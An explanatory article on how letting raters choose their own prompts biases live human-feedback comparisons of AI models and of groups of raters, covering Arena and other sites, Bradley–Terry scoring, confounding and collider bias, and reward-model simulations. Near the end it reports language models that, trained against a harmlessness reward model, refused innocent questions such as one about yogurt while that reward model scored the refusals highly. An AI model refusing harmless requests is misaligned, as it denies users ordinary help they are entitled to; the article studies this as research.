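# How letting raters choose their own prompts biases comparisons of AI models and of groups of people

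## How live feedback on AI models is collected

Live human feedback is a way of evaluating AI models in which people converse with a model and then judge its answers. These models are mostly large language models, programs that respond to text with text. The text a person types in is called a prompt. The older method of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed list of questions that usually comes with an answer key. Live feedback has no answer key, so raters judge answers by their own preferences, and in most cases they also wrote the prompts.

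Letting raters choose their own prompts captures what people want from AI models, which a preset list of prompts may miss. But it also means that different raters judge the models on different tasks. A programmer might ask for a bug fix, for example, while a student asks for help with an essay. If their ratings differ, the cause may be the tasks, the models or the two people's preferences.

### A rating session

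The best-known collector of live feedback is Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes on 427 text models.

A session on Arena starts when a visitor types a prompt, on any subject and in any language. The platform picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation if the first answers are not enough to decide between them, and then votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four buttons the site offered in 2023 and 2024: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, which keeps their reputations from influencing it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast once the names are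 visible does not count towards the ranking.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask raters to compare answers instead of grading them because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. They also put no ready-made prompts on the site because they wanted varied questions that resembled real use.

Chen and colleagues used the public log of August 2024, which covers 1.8 million of these comparisons. Each entry includes the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, the lengths of the texts, automatic labels for the type and difficulty of the task, and a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address. The log omits the wording of the prompt and the voter's age and occupation.

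The French government runs its own comparison site, compar:IA, mainly for French speakers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a session much like Arena's, except that users can also react to individual messages during the conversation. The site suggests prompts, but fewer than 6% of queries use them. Some users also choose which models to compare. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the site's French votes, 72% of votes with a clear winner came from random pairs of models and 19% from pairs the user had selected.

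Researchers who recruit and pay a panel of raters can ask for more detailed feedback than a single click. In the PRISM project, up to four models answer the opening prompt, and the participant rates each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stores as a number from 1 to 100. In HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment company Prolific, participants talk to two anonymous models for at least three turns and then compare them on five criteria. Both projects also collect demographic information about the raters.

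In a standard Arena session, visitors do not choose which models appear. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model typically has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and the score calculation reweights the votes to correct for any differences in how often models appear. This reweighting does not adjust for what visitors ask.

### Who decides what to ask

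Researchers can get prompts in three ways. They can let raters write whatever they like. One visitor to the Arena in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) asked for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around an unfortunate adventurer. They can also let raters write freely within a loose theme. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants for some conversations about anything, some about their values, and some about a subject on which people in their community would disagree. Or researchers can set the task themselves. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), three reviewers compared two models' summaries of the same ten applications without knowing which model had written which.

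A *chosen prompt* is one that the rater writes or picks before judging the answers. Prompts under a loose theme also count as chosen, because the theme narrows the choice without removing it. An *assigned prompt* is one that the researcher gives to the rater, either fixed in advance or drawn at random. The funding test used assigned prompts, and GPT-4o won 21 of the 30 votes against Gemini 1.5 Pro. No reviewer could have influenced that result by asking for something one of the models does well. But the test covered only ten summaries of funding applications, which provide little evidence of how either model would handle a recipe or a proof.

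Chiang and colleagues give two reasons for letting raters choose their own prompts. A fixed list cannot reproduce the open-ended way people use chatbots, and once the list is public, its questions can leak into training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. Both are sound reasons to want fresh prompts from real users, but a researcher could collect such prompts from one group of people and assign them to another.

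The *prompt mix* of a dataset is the proportion of its prompts in each topic, task, language and level of difficulty. It varies considerably between sites. English accounted for 77% of the conversations in Arena's first nine months, and French for 89% of the prompts on compar:IA. Termignon and colleagues sorted compar:IA's prompts by subject and found that about a third fell under either science and technology or education. They suspect this is because the site is popular in schools.

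The mix of prompts can also change when a platform changes its rules. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began to count the resulting votes. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these comparisons lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and tasks with detailed instructions. The list contained the same models on 11 May and 13 May, but the mix of prompts used to compare them had begun to change.

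### From votes to scores

A pile of votes on pairs is not yet a ranking. Most rankings of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each AI model one score and derives from the scores how often one model beats another. If ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the score, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

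where *e* is the constant 2.718. Only the gap between the two scores matters. With no gap the formula gives 50%, and as A's lead grows the probability climbs towards 100% without reaching it. To find the scores, a computer searches for the set of numbers under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. In the version LMSYS described in 2023, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

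The formula can also compare models that raters have never compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, and B wins 60% of its contests with C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so A is favoured over C by 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed on a site with hundreds of models. The formula assumes that a model's strength is a single quantity that stays the same whichever opponent it faces.

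Arena first ranked models with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS switched to the current method in December 2023, reasoning that most language models, unlike chess players, do not improve or decline between games, and that the site had the full history of votes and could fit all the scores at once. The published scores still look like chess ratings because Arena rescales them and adds 1,000, which does not change the predictions.

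On the chess scale the formula takes the form that *Foundation Model Engineering* gives for Elo ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with *R* for the published rating. On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. Seven points put the leader's expected share of the votes between them at 51%, close to a coin toss. Granite 4.1 8B, a much cheaper model, stood at 1,305. Against that one the leader's expected share is about 78%, so even a gap of 222 points leaves the weaker model with more than one vote in five.

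The formula has no term for the prompt or the rater, so each score summarizes votes from whoever took part, on whatever they asked, while votes were being collected. Analysts can add such terms, and some rankings do adjust for features of the answers or the setting. In the plain model, however, a vote on a sonnet and a vote on a spreadsheet formula measure the same quantity.

### What the votes are for

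The most visible use of live feedback is the public leaderboard. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses Arena's ranking and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. Developers also submit unreleased models under code names and privately receive the results and data from the conversations. Chen and colleagues note that providers watch ratings for signs that a new version has got worse, and that buyers use the leaderboards to choose models.

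Developers also use preferences to train the models themselves. A developer can take many pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred, and train a *reward model*, a second program that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores more new answers than any human panel could, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls reward modelling a crucial step in aligning language models with human values, and lists distortions due to differences between users among its persistent problems. An error in a reward model can affect more people than an error in a leaderboard, because it can pass into the behaviour of a system that millions use.

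Smaller collections are used for the same purposes. The compar:IA team surveyed people who had requested its data. Only 25 replied, and their most common purpose was training models, ahead of research and evaluation.

### Two kinds of conclusion

People use live feedback to conclude that one model is better than another, or that one group of people has a stronger preference for a model than another group does. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) draws the second kind of conclusion from the HUMAINE data. Among British participants, Magistral Medium ranked second of 28 models for those aged 18 to 34 and tenth for those aged 55 and over. Because participants picked their own topics, the gap might mean either that older people like that model's answers less or that they ask for things it does less well.

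To say which, one first has to define the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. "The average commute in Lyon" could cover everyone who lives in the city or everyone who works there, on a weekday in March or over a whole year, and each version can have a different answer. "Model A is better than model B" is also incomplete until it specifies the people and the prompts. A complete version would be the share of votes A would win against B if French schoolteachers judged answers to the questions they ask at work. For the two age groups, one can ask how the ratings differ when each group asks its own questions, or how they would differ if both judged answers to the same questions. Both are reasonable questions, and their answers may differ.

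*Confounding* is the distortion of a comparison by something that affects both the thing compared and the outcome. Suppose one driving instructor's pupils pass their test far more often than another's. If people who already drive well tend to sign up with the first instructor, their earlier skill affects both who teaches them and whether they pass, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how well each instructor teaches.

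LMSYS may have seen this happen in 2023. The March version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57% of votes between the two. But the March version had left the site in late June, so the two had collected many of their votes in different months. LMSYS listed a change in the site's users and their prompts as one possible explanation, along with the simpler one that people preferred the older version. LMSYS put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes the model was still doing well against the others. This suggests that timing doesn't explain the whole gap, although 1,000 votes is a small sample.

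*Selection bias* is a distortion that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. Early buyers of a product tend to like it more than later buyers do, a pattern that Chen and colleagues take from research on online reviews. The average star rating from the first month will therefore overestimate how much the wider public will like the product, even if every reviewer was honest.

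Live feedback has several such filters. Most people do not visit a comparison site, and some visitors ask a question, read the answers and leave without voting. By February 2026 compar:IA had received more than 600,000 prompts and about 250,000 votes. Part of that difference comes from conversations with several prompts and a single vote, and part may come from people who never voted. Termignon and colleagues say that the prompts, the user population and self-selection influence their own leaderboard, and advise readers to treat its positions as indicative.

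## When choice of prompt biases a comparison, and when it does not

To tell whether a comparison suffers from confounding or selection bias, one needs an account of who asked what, which models answered, and who stayed to vote. Medical statisticians and economists write such accounts as causal models, which describe what influences what. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wrote one for preference votes, and it helps with comparing both AI models and groups of people.

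### Votes as the results of an experiment

In a drug trial, patients receive a treatment and researchers record an outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a vote in the same terms. The treatment is the prompt *x* and the two answers *y* and *y′* that the rater reads. The outcome is the vote *L*, which is 1 if the rater prefers *y* and 0 if the rater prefers *y′*.

Each rater also has *potential outcomes*, written *L(x; y, y′)*, which are the votes they would cast on every combination of prompt and answers they could have seen. A baker who visits Arena for a bread recipe even has a potential vote on two answers about tax law, although nobody will ever observe it.

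A researcher would like to know the average potential outcome, which is the share of all raters who would prefer *y* to *y′* as an answer to *x*. The data contain only the votes of people who did see that combination. The two averages are equal,

$$E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L \mid X = x,\ Y = y,\ Y' = y']$$

if three assumptions hold. Here *E* stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among the cases in which".

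*Consistency* means that the recorded vote is the one the rater would cast on that combination. This is hard to doubt when the prompt is an exact text, but it gets vaguer once an analyst sorts prompts into categories. *How work hours affect well-being* describes the same difficulty with a ten-hour increase in someone's working week, which could have different consequences depending on whether it came from a promotion or from understaffing. Likewise, "a coding prompt" could be about fixing a missing bracket or designing a database.

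*Unconfoundedness* means that the people who saw one combination have the same potential votes, on average, as the people who saw another. If a researcher assigns prompts at random, this holds by design. If raters choose their prompts, it is an assumption about the raters. No number of votes can confirm it, because nobody observes how raters would have voted on prompts they didn't choose, such as how a baker would have voted on a question about tax law.

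*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every combination has some chance of appearing. Free text can't realistically meet this condition as stated, because often only one person judges a given prompt and its answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate it in terms of features, such as the topic, the type of task, and the length and correctness of the answers, so that only every combination of features needs a chance of appearing. But the features must include everything that affects the vote, so a list with topic but not difficulty would probably fail.

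These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for inferring cause and effect from votes. Data from several settings can sometimes make up for a violated assumption.

### A hidden trait behind both prompt and vote

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the problem as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The letter *C* stands for whatever the data leave out about the user, such as expertise or the purpose of the conversation. When users write their own prompts, the relevant part of the graph is

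$$\text{prompt} \longleftarrow C \longrightarrow \text{vote}$$

together with an arrow from the prompt to the vote. *C* is a confounder, because it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

The paper's example is a site used by medical experts and lay people. The experts ask more about niche topics, the models reply with complex answers full of jargon, and the experts tend to like such answers because of their work. An analyst who pools the votes will find that jargon does well on niche medical questions. This is true for the people who asked those questions, but it is weak evidence about patients, few of whom asked any. A reward model trained on the votes could therefore lead a chatbot to give answers that patients cannot follow. The paper also includes an experiment with artificial confounding that measures how badly reward models can fail in this way.

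The problem also arises when people choose what to read. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of hate speech. People who use it are more likely to seek it out and more likely to rate it highly, so ratings from self-selected readers make it look more acceptable than it is to readers in general. Lin and colleagues point out that many crowdsourced datasets avoid this because researchers assign texts to annotators at random.

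Randomly assigning prompts removes the arrow from *C* to the prompt but leaves the arrow from *C* to the vote, so experts still like jargon that lay people don't. The average vote correctly describes the whole pool of raters, but it blends two opinions, and a model tuned to it may suit neither group well.

An analyst who knows each rater's expertise can also compare experts only with experts and lay people only with lay people. This requires overlap within each group, and letting raters choose their prompts can remove that overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine one set of labellers who check whether a model is helpful and another who check whether it is harmless. The first set writes requests for assistance, and the second tries to provoke harmful replies. If neither ever writes the other's kind of prompt, no number of such votes would reveal how the helpfulness labellers would judge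 replies to a provocation.

### Two models answering the same prompt

Letting raters choose their own prompts is less of a problem for comparisons between models. When a site picks both models at random, as Arena does, the visitor's expertise can shape the prompt but not the choice of models. If a cardiologist asks about a rare arrhythmia, both models get the same question and the same judge, so the comparison is fair for that prompt, even though the cardiologist and the question are unusual.

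The random draw matters because users of compar:IA who pick the two models themselves can match them to the question. Their votes then measure how the two models compare on prompts from people who were curious about that pair.

Comparing two answers side by side also removes some effects of the prompt. Suppose the value a rater places on an answer is the sum of one part that depends on the answer and another that depends only on the prompt. A dull question then lowers the value of both answers equally, so the difference between them, which decides the vote, stays the same. Averaging slider ratings over different prompts does not remove this effect, so a group that asks dull questions will give lower ratings to every model.

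Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that prompts rarely work so simply. Their example is conciseness. The ideal summary is more concise than the ideal story, so a terse model may win on summaries and lose on stories. Each of those contests is fair, but the terse model's overall share of votes depends on how many people asked for summaries. The prompt mix can bias a comparison of models when the gap between the models varies with the kind of prompt and people ask for different things in different contests.

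### From fair contests to a ranking

A ranking combines votes on many pairs of models, and different pairs may have been compared on different prompts. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers to every prompt. They have never been compared with each other, but each has been compared with an older model, M, and wins 80% of votes on essays and 40% on code. A was compared with M in a month when half of the prompts were for essays and half for code, so it won 60% of the votes. B was compared with M in a month when only a quarter were for essays and the rest were for code, so it won 50%. The Bradley–Terry model turns these results into odds of beating M of 1.5 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B, and predicts that A would win 60% of votes against B, when it would actually win 50%.

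Arena's reweighting does not correct for this, because it adjusts only for how often each pair of models appears. Chiang and colleagues argue that their estimated win rates are unbiased, but they assume that each pair's true win rate stays constant. It may change if, for example, visitors ask for more code in autumn than in spring. The problem shrinks when all models are on the site at the same time and the site picks pairs without regard to the prompt, because every pair then gets roughly the same mix of prompts. It grows when models join and leave at different times.

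Follow-up questions cause a different problem, because visitors write them after reading both models' answers. The vote is still a fair comparison of two conversations that began with the same prompt, but bias arises when an analyst sorts conversations by what happened later. If a model's code often fails, many of its conversations will turn into debugging sessions, and a ranking for "debugging" will include many of its failures. The effect is probably small on Arena, where conversations averaged 1.3 turns by January 2024.

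Selection matters more in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues had the model that a participant rated highest in the opening turn continue the conversation, and from then on the participant rated pairs of answers from that model alone. A model's later ratings therefore come only from people who had just preferred it to the alternatives. A model that appeals strongly to only a few people could score well on those turns, so the opening turn is the safer basis for comparing models.

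Visitors who leave without voting can also distort the result. Suppose 100 people see answers from A and B, and half prefer each. A's answers are very long, and people who dislike long answers tend to close the page, so 40 of the 50 who prefer A vote, but only 20 of the 50 who prefer B do. A receives 40 of the 60 votes, or 67%, although opinion was evenly split. Choosing the models at random cannot prevent this, because people leave after the models are chosen. The result is biased because whether people vote is related to which model they prefer. A low voting rate does no harm by itself. If 30 people from each side had voted, the result would have correctly shown an even split.

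Laboratory researchers face the same problem when animals die before the end of a study. *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research* models an experiment in which both the treatment and the size of the initial infarct (tissue killed by lack of blood) affect an animal's welfare, and animals in poor condition are less likely to survive. Treatment and infarct size are unrelated at the start but become related among the survivors, so comparing treated and untreated survivors mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of infarct size.

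### Using the result for other prompts

Even a flawless set of votes only reflects preferences among the answers people saw to the prompts they asked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that respondents cannot select a viewpoint missing from the candidate answers. The result also may not hold for a buyer who plans to use different prompts.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) proposes that the analyst first state the target mix of tasks, then check that both systems have results on every kind of task in it. If either system lacks results on some kind of task, the comparison requires further assumptions. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate how far the mix would have to shift to erase the leader's advantage. Huang calls this distance the sign-flip radius. In the example above, A leads M by 60% to 40% when half of the prompts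 are essays and ties with M when a quarter are, so the mix would have to shift by 25 percentage points from essays to code. A's lead over M is no reason for a buyer whose staff mostly write code to choose A.

Huang compared all 45 pairs of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The winner depended on how the tasks were weighted in only one pair. Five pairs had a stable winner, and in the other 39 the gap was too small or too uncertain to name one. This suggests that close rankings are more often unreliable because there is too little evidence than because the mix of tasks is unrepresentative. But these were all software tasks and the entries were all strong, so the mix had little chance to affect the results.

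Arena's prompts vary much more. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rankings to subsets of a dataset of about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models. The top five models' ranks within a language family differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the smaller language families have few votes for 52 models. The rest could arise because the models write some languages badly, or because speakers of those languages want something different from a model. Arena's public data contain too little information about the voters to distinguish these explanations.

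### Two differences between groups

Assigning models to raters at random does not separate a group's tastes from its choice of questions, because a website cannot assign raters' age or country at random. In a hypothetical example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask more about aliens, a topic GPT-4 knows little about, and so they seem to dislike GPT-4.

Two quantities are easy to confuse here. The *overall group difference* is the difference between the groups' votes when each group asks what it normally asks. The *same-prompt group difference* is the difference when both groups judge answers to the same prompts. Let *w*₁(*x*) be the share of group 1 that would prefer model A on prompts of kind *x*, let *p*₁(*x*) be the share of group 1's prompts that are of that kind, and define *w*₂ and *p*₂ in the same way for group 2. Then

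$$\text{overall difference} = \sum_x p_1(x)\,w_1(x) - \sum_x p_2(x)\,w_2(x)$$

$$\text{same-prompt difference} = \sum_x q(x)\,\big[w_1(x) - w_2(x)\big]$$

where *q* is a single prompt mix that applies to both groups.

Suppose both groups prefer model A on 70% of recipe prompts and 40% of political prompts. Their tastes are identical, but they ask about different things.

| | Recipe prompts | Political prompts | Votes for A |
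|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% of prompts | 20% of prompts | 64% |
| Group 2 | 20% of prompts | 80% of prompts | 46% |

Group 1's figure is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, and group 2's is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. The overall difference is 18 percentage points, but the difference on the same prompts is zero. An analyst who knows each prompt's topic can recover that second figure by reweighting the votes.

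A public body that wants to buy each group the model that suits its current use should look at the overall figures, and would buy A for group 1 and A's rival for group 2. A developer who wants to know whether the two groups need differently trained models should look at the same-prompt difference, and would conclude that they don't. The overall figures of 64% and 46% don't show that group 1 has a stronger taste for A.

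The prompt mix can also hide a real difference in taste. Suppose 20% of group 2's prompts are still about recipes, but the group now prefers A on 88% of recipe prompts and 58% of political ones. It then prefers A more often than group 1 does on both topics, by 18 points. Yet its overall figure is 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 58% = 64%, the same as group 1's, so an analyst who looked only at the totals would report no difference.

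When the difference in tastes between groups varies by topic, the same-prompt difference depends on *q*. Two groups that agree about recipes but disagree about politics will look close together when most prompts are about recipes, and further apart as the share of political prompts rises. A study that reports a same-prompt difference therefore has to say which prompts it used.

### What equal or unequal results can mean

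The same issue arises in research on whether prediction software treats groups fairly. Analysts often measure a program's accuracy separately by race or sex and take a gap as a sign of unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally if the groups' circumstances differ. Neither more data nor a perfectly representative sample will close such a gap.

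They distinguish several causes, two of which apply directly to votes. Under *covariate shift*, the groups differ in their inputs, but the same input leads to the same outcome in both. The recipe example fits this, with prompts as inputs and votes as outcomes. Under *outcome shift*, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but something unmeasured makes the outcomes differ. An example would be two groups that ask the same things but like different answers. Real groups can easily differ in both ways at once.

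To tell the causes apart, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's result with the result for the whole population, after adjusting the population's inputs to match the group's. Any remaining gap is evidence that the inputs do not explain everything. They tried this on American census data, splitting the results by race and ethnicity. Differences in the measured inputs explained much of the gap in accuracy when predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, but generally not when predicting whether a person had public health insurance. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that the input mix explains a gap or that it doesn't.

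This check can mislead when raters choose their own prompts, because two groups may have almost no inputs in common. The adjusted population then consists almost entirely of the group itself. For example, if nearly all prompts in Basque come from one region, comparing that region's voters with "everyone who asks in Basque" means comparing them with themselves, and the gap will vanish whatever their tastes are. Pfohl and colleagues found in simulations that when groups barely overlap, the inputs seem to explain the whole difference even if the true cause lies elsewhere. An analyst should therefore check the overlap before taking a vanished gap as evidence that the prompts explain the difference.

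### When matching on the prompt misleads

Comparing the groups only on prompts that both have asked works in the recipe example because people who ask for recipes in group 1 are just like people who ask for recipes in group 2. Without that similarity, matching on prompts can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 expert programmers and 800 novices. In both groups, experts prefer model A on coding prompts 80% of the time, and novices prefer it 40% of the time. If everyone judged answers to the same coding prompts, A would get 160 votes from experts and 320 from novices in each group, or 48%, so the true same-prompt difference between the groups is zero.

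Now suppose people choose their own prompts. In group 1, half of the experts and half of the novices ask about coding, perhaps because a school course requires it. In group 2, half of the experts ask about coding, but only a tenth of the novices do.

| Among people who ask about coding | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 100 |
| Novices | 400 | 80 |
| Votes for A | 240 of 500 | 112 of 180 |
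| A's share | 48% | 62% |

On coding prompts, group 2 votes for A 14 points more often than group 1. The entire gap is due to expertise, since 56% of the coders in group 2 are experts, compared with 20% in group 1. An analyst who matches on coding prompts would measure the gap correctly but may well conclude, wrongly, that group 2 has a stronger taste for A.

In the language of graphs, the prompt is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence:

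$$\text{group} \longrightarrow \text{prompt} \longleftarrow \text{expertise} \longrightarrow \text{vote}$$

Group and expertise are unrelated among people as a whole, since a fifth of each group are experts, but they become related once the analyst looks only at people who asked about coding. A coding question from someone in group 2 is a strong sign of expertise, because novices there rarely ask one, while in group 1 it is no sign at all, because everyone is equally likely to ask. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a collider can cause bias if the analyst holds it fixed, whereas a confounder can cause bias if the analyst does not. Elwert and Winship (2014) include controlling for a variable, sorting by it and selecting on it among the ways of holding it fixed, so filtering for coding prompts counts as holding the choice of prompt fixed.

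*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a selective school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the school's pupils. The paper also describes a British symptom-tracking app whose users were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection if they took ACE inhibitors, a common blood-pressure drug, even after adjustment for age, weight and several illnesses. Among users who had taken a test, the drug appeared mildly protective. The app's researchers calculated that non-random participation alone could explain the first result.

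Choosing different prompts does not always bias the comparison. Griffith and colleagues show that the distortion disappears if the two influences on the collider multiply exactly. Suppose that half of the experts and a tenth of the novices in group 1 ask about coding, and that both rates are half as high in group 2, at 25% and 5%. Experts are five times as likely as novices to ask in both groups, so the coders in each group include the same proportion of experts. A then gets 62% in each group, and the measured difference is correctly zero. The bias comes from a difference between the groups in *which of their members* ask a question, not from a difference in how often they ask it alone.

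PRISM contains a small test of matching. Kirk and colleagues searched for clusters of prompts with the same meaning, including one, "Does God exist?", from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People still disagreed about the answers in such clusters, so differences in topic cannot fully explain disagreement in that dataset. It is harder to generalize from these clusters to religious and irreligious people as a whole. An unbeliever who chooses to ask a chatbot about God may be more curious about religion than most unbelievers are, and fourteen people are too few to find out.

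Matching on the prompt can also remove a part of the overall group difference that the analyst wanted to keep, the part that comes from the groups asking different things, and it can create a false link between group and expertise. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* discusses a similar mistake in studies of how a mother's education affects her child's. Some researchers hold the father's education fixed, although the mother's education may influence whom she has children with. This removes one of the ways her education affects the child's, and it creates a false link between her education and the father's unmeasured traits.

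In this example, a researcher who has measured expertise can remove the bias by comparing the groups within each level of expertise. Experts in both groups prefer A 80% of the time and novices in both groups 40%, so the gap disappears. Usually the relevant trait is unmeasured or unknown. Assigning the prompts removes the bias even then, because neither group nor expertise influences which prompt a rater gets, so the prompt is no longer a collider.

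Assigning prompts does not remove any bias from who chooses to take part, because people decide whether to visit a comparison site or join a panel before anyone gives them a prompt. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) treats both joining a study and dropping out of it as possible colliders. If the older visitors are mainly technology enthusiasts, while all sorts of younger people visit, the older visitors will be unusually enthusiastic for their age. Giving both groups identical prompts would produce a fair comparison of the visitors, but that comparison could still be misleading about how older and younger people differ in general.

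## Simulations in which the strength of the bias is known

With real votes, nobody can check how far a biased estimate is from the truth. In a simulation, researchers decide what the truth is, add a known amount of bias and measure the error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did this for reward models, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) did it for a leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

### Raters who judge only their own kind of prompt

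The reward-model experiment uses HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on it, partly because it is widely used. Each entry has a prompt, two replies and a label that marks the better reply. In the *helpful* subset, the prompts are mostly requests for assistance, and the labels mark the more helpful reply. In the *harmless* subset, people tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the labels mark the less harmful reply. The original data therefore have no labels for how harmless a reply to an ordinary request is, or for how helpful a reply to a provocation is.

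In 2024 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell filled this gap with synthetic labels, which estimate how each pair of replies would have fared under the other aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call these labels counterfactual, because they stand in for judgements that nobody made. With two labels for every pair, they could build training sets in which the prompts matched the raters' aims as often as they liked. The parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) sets how often:

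$$\rho = P(\text{prompt type matches the rater's aim})$$

At ρ = 1.0, the helpfulness raters judge only requests for assistance and the harmlessness raters judge only provocations, as in the original dataset. At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt is independent of the rater's aim, as if a researcher had assigned prompts at random. The experiment used six training sets, with ρ from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and each set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each aim.

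Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on each set. All three receive the rater's aim as an input, but not the type of prompt. The *Base* model feeds the text and the aim into a single network. The *Multihead* model first condenses the text into a list of numbers that serves both aims, then passes the list to one of two scoring networks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The *Adversarial* model adds to this design a network trained to guess the rater's aim from the condensed text. Training pushes the main model to make that guess fail. This should remove features that only reveal the type of prompt and keep those that make a reply good.

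The table gives the percentage of unseen comparisons in which each model picked the reply that the label favoured. Guessing would score 50%.

| ρ in training | Base, matched | Base, mismatched | Multihead, matched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, matched | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
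| 0.9 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 68.4 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

On mismatched prompts, all three models fall below 55% accuracy at ρ = 1.0. The Adversarial model drops from 63.7% to 53.5%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy on matched prompts rises by two points, probably because its training data contains more of them. A developer who tested the model only on data collected in the same way would therefore see a slight improvement and miss the much larger drop on mismatched prompts.

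A small amount of overlap helps a lot if the model can use it. When one comparison in ten is mismatched, the Adversarial model recovers 5.4 of the 10.2 points it had lost, but the Base model gains only one point. With no mismatched comparisons, the more elaborate designs do slightly worse than the Base model, so a better architecture does not make up for missing overlap.

One limit of the experiment is that the labels for mismatched prompts are synthetic, so some of the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy may come from the labels. This matters less for the decline in accuracy as ρ rises, because the source of the labels stays the same. The larger limit is that the models are given each rater's aim, so the experiment measures the effect of losing overlap when the confounder is observed. Most live feedback does not record what the rater was trying to do, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar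 acknowledge that their set-up does not cover that harder case. They suggest asking raters to explain their choices, which would give some evidence of their aims.

In the original HH-RLHF data, ρ is 1.0, the most extreme setting. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports what may be a consequence. Language models trained to score well on a harmlessness reward model built from HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. That reward model gave the refusals high scores, while a second reward model not used in the training gave them low ones. The paper does not trace the cause, but the composition of the harmless subset is a plausible one. Refusing is often the better reply to a provocation, and a reward model trained on harmlessness judgments of provocations alone would get little training signal against refusing innocent questions. The problem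 did not appear with BeaverTails, whose prompts really are harmful.

### Features that rise and fall together

Prompts can also make it hard to tell why raters like an answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of questions about work, which tend to get answers in a formal tone. If nearly all formal answers in a dataset are about work, the votes provide little evidence of whether people like formality in answers about other things.

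One simulation of this kind of problem used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. It defined an answer's true value as a quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. The answer with the higher value won. The reward models were given the texts and the winners but not the scores, so they had to learn from the text what made an answer win.

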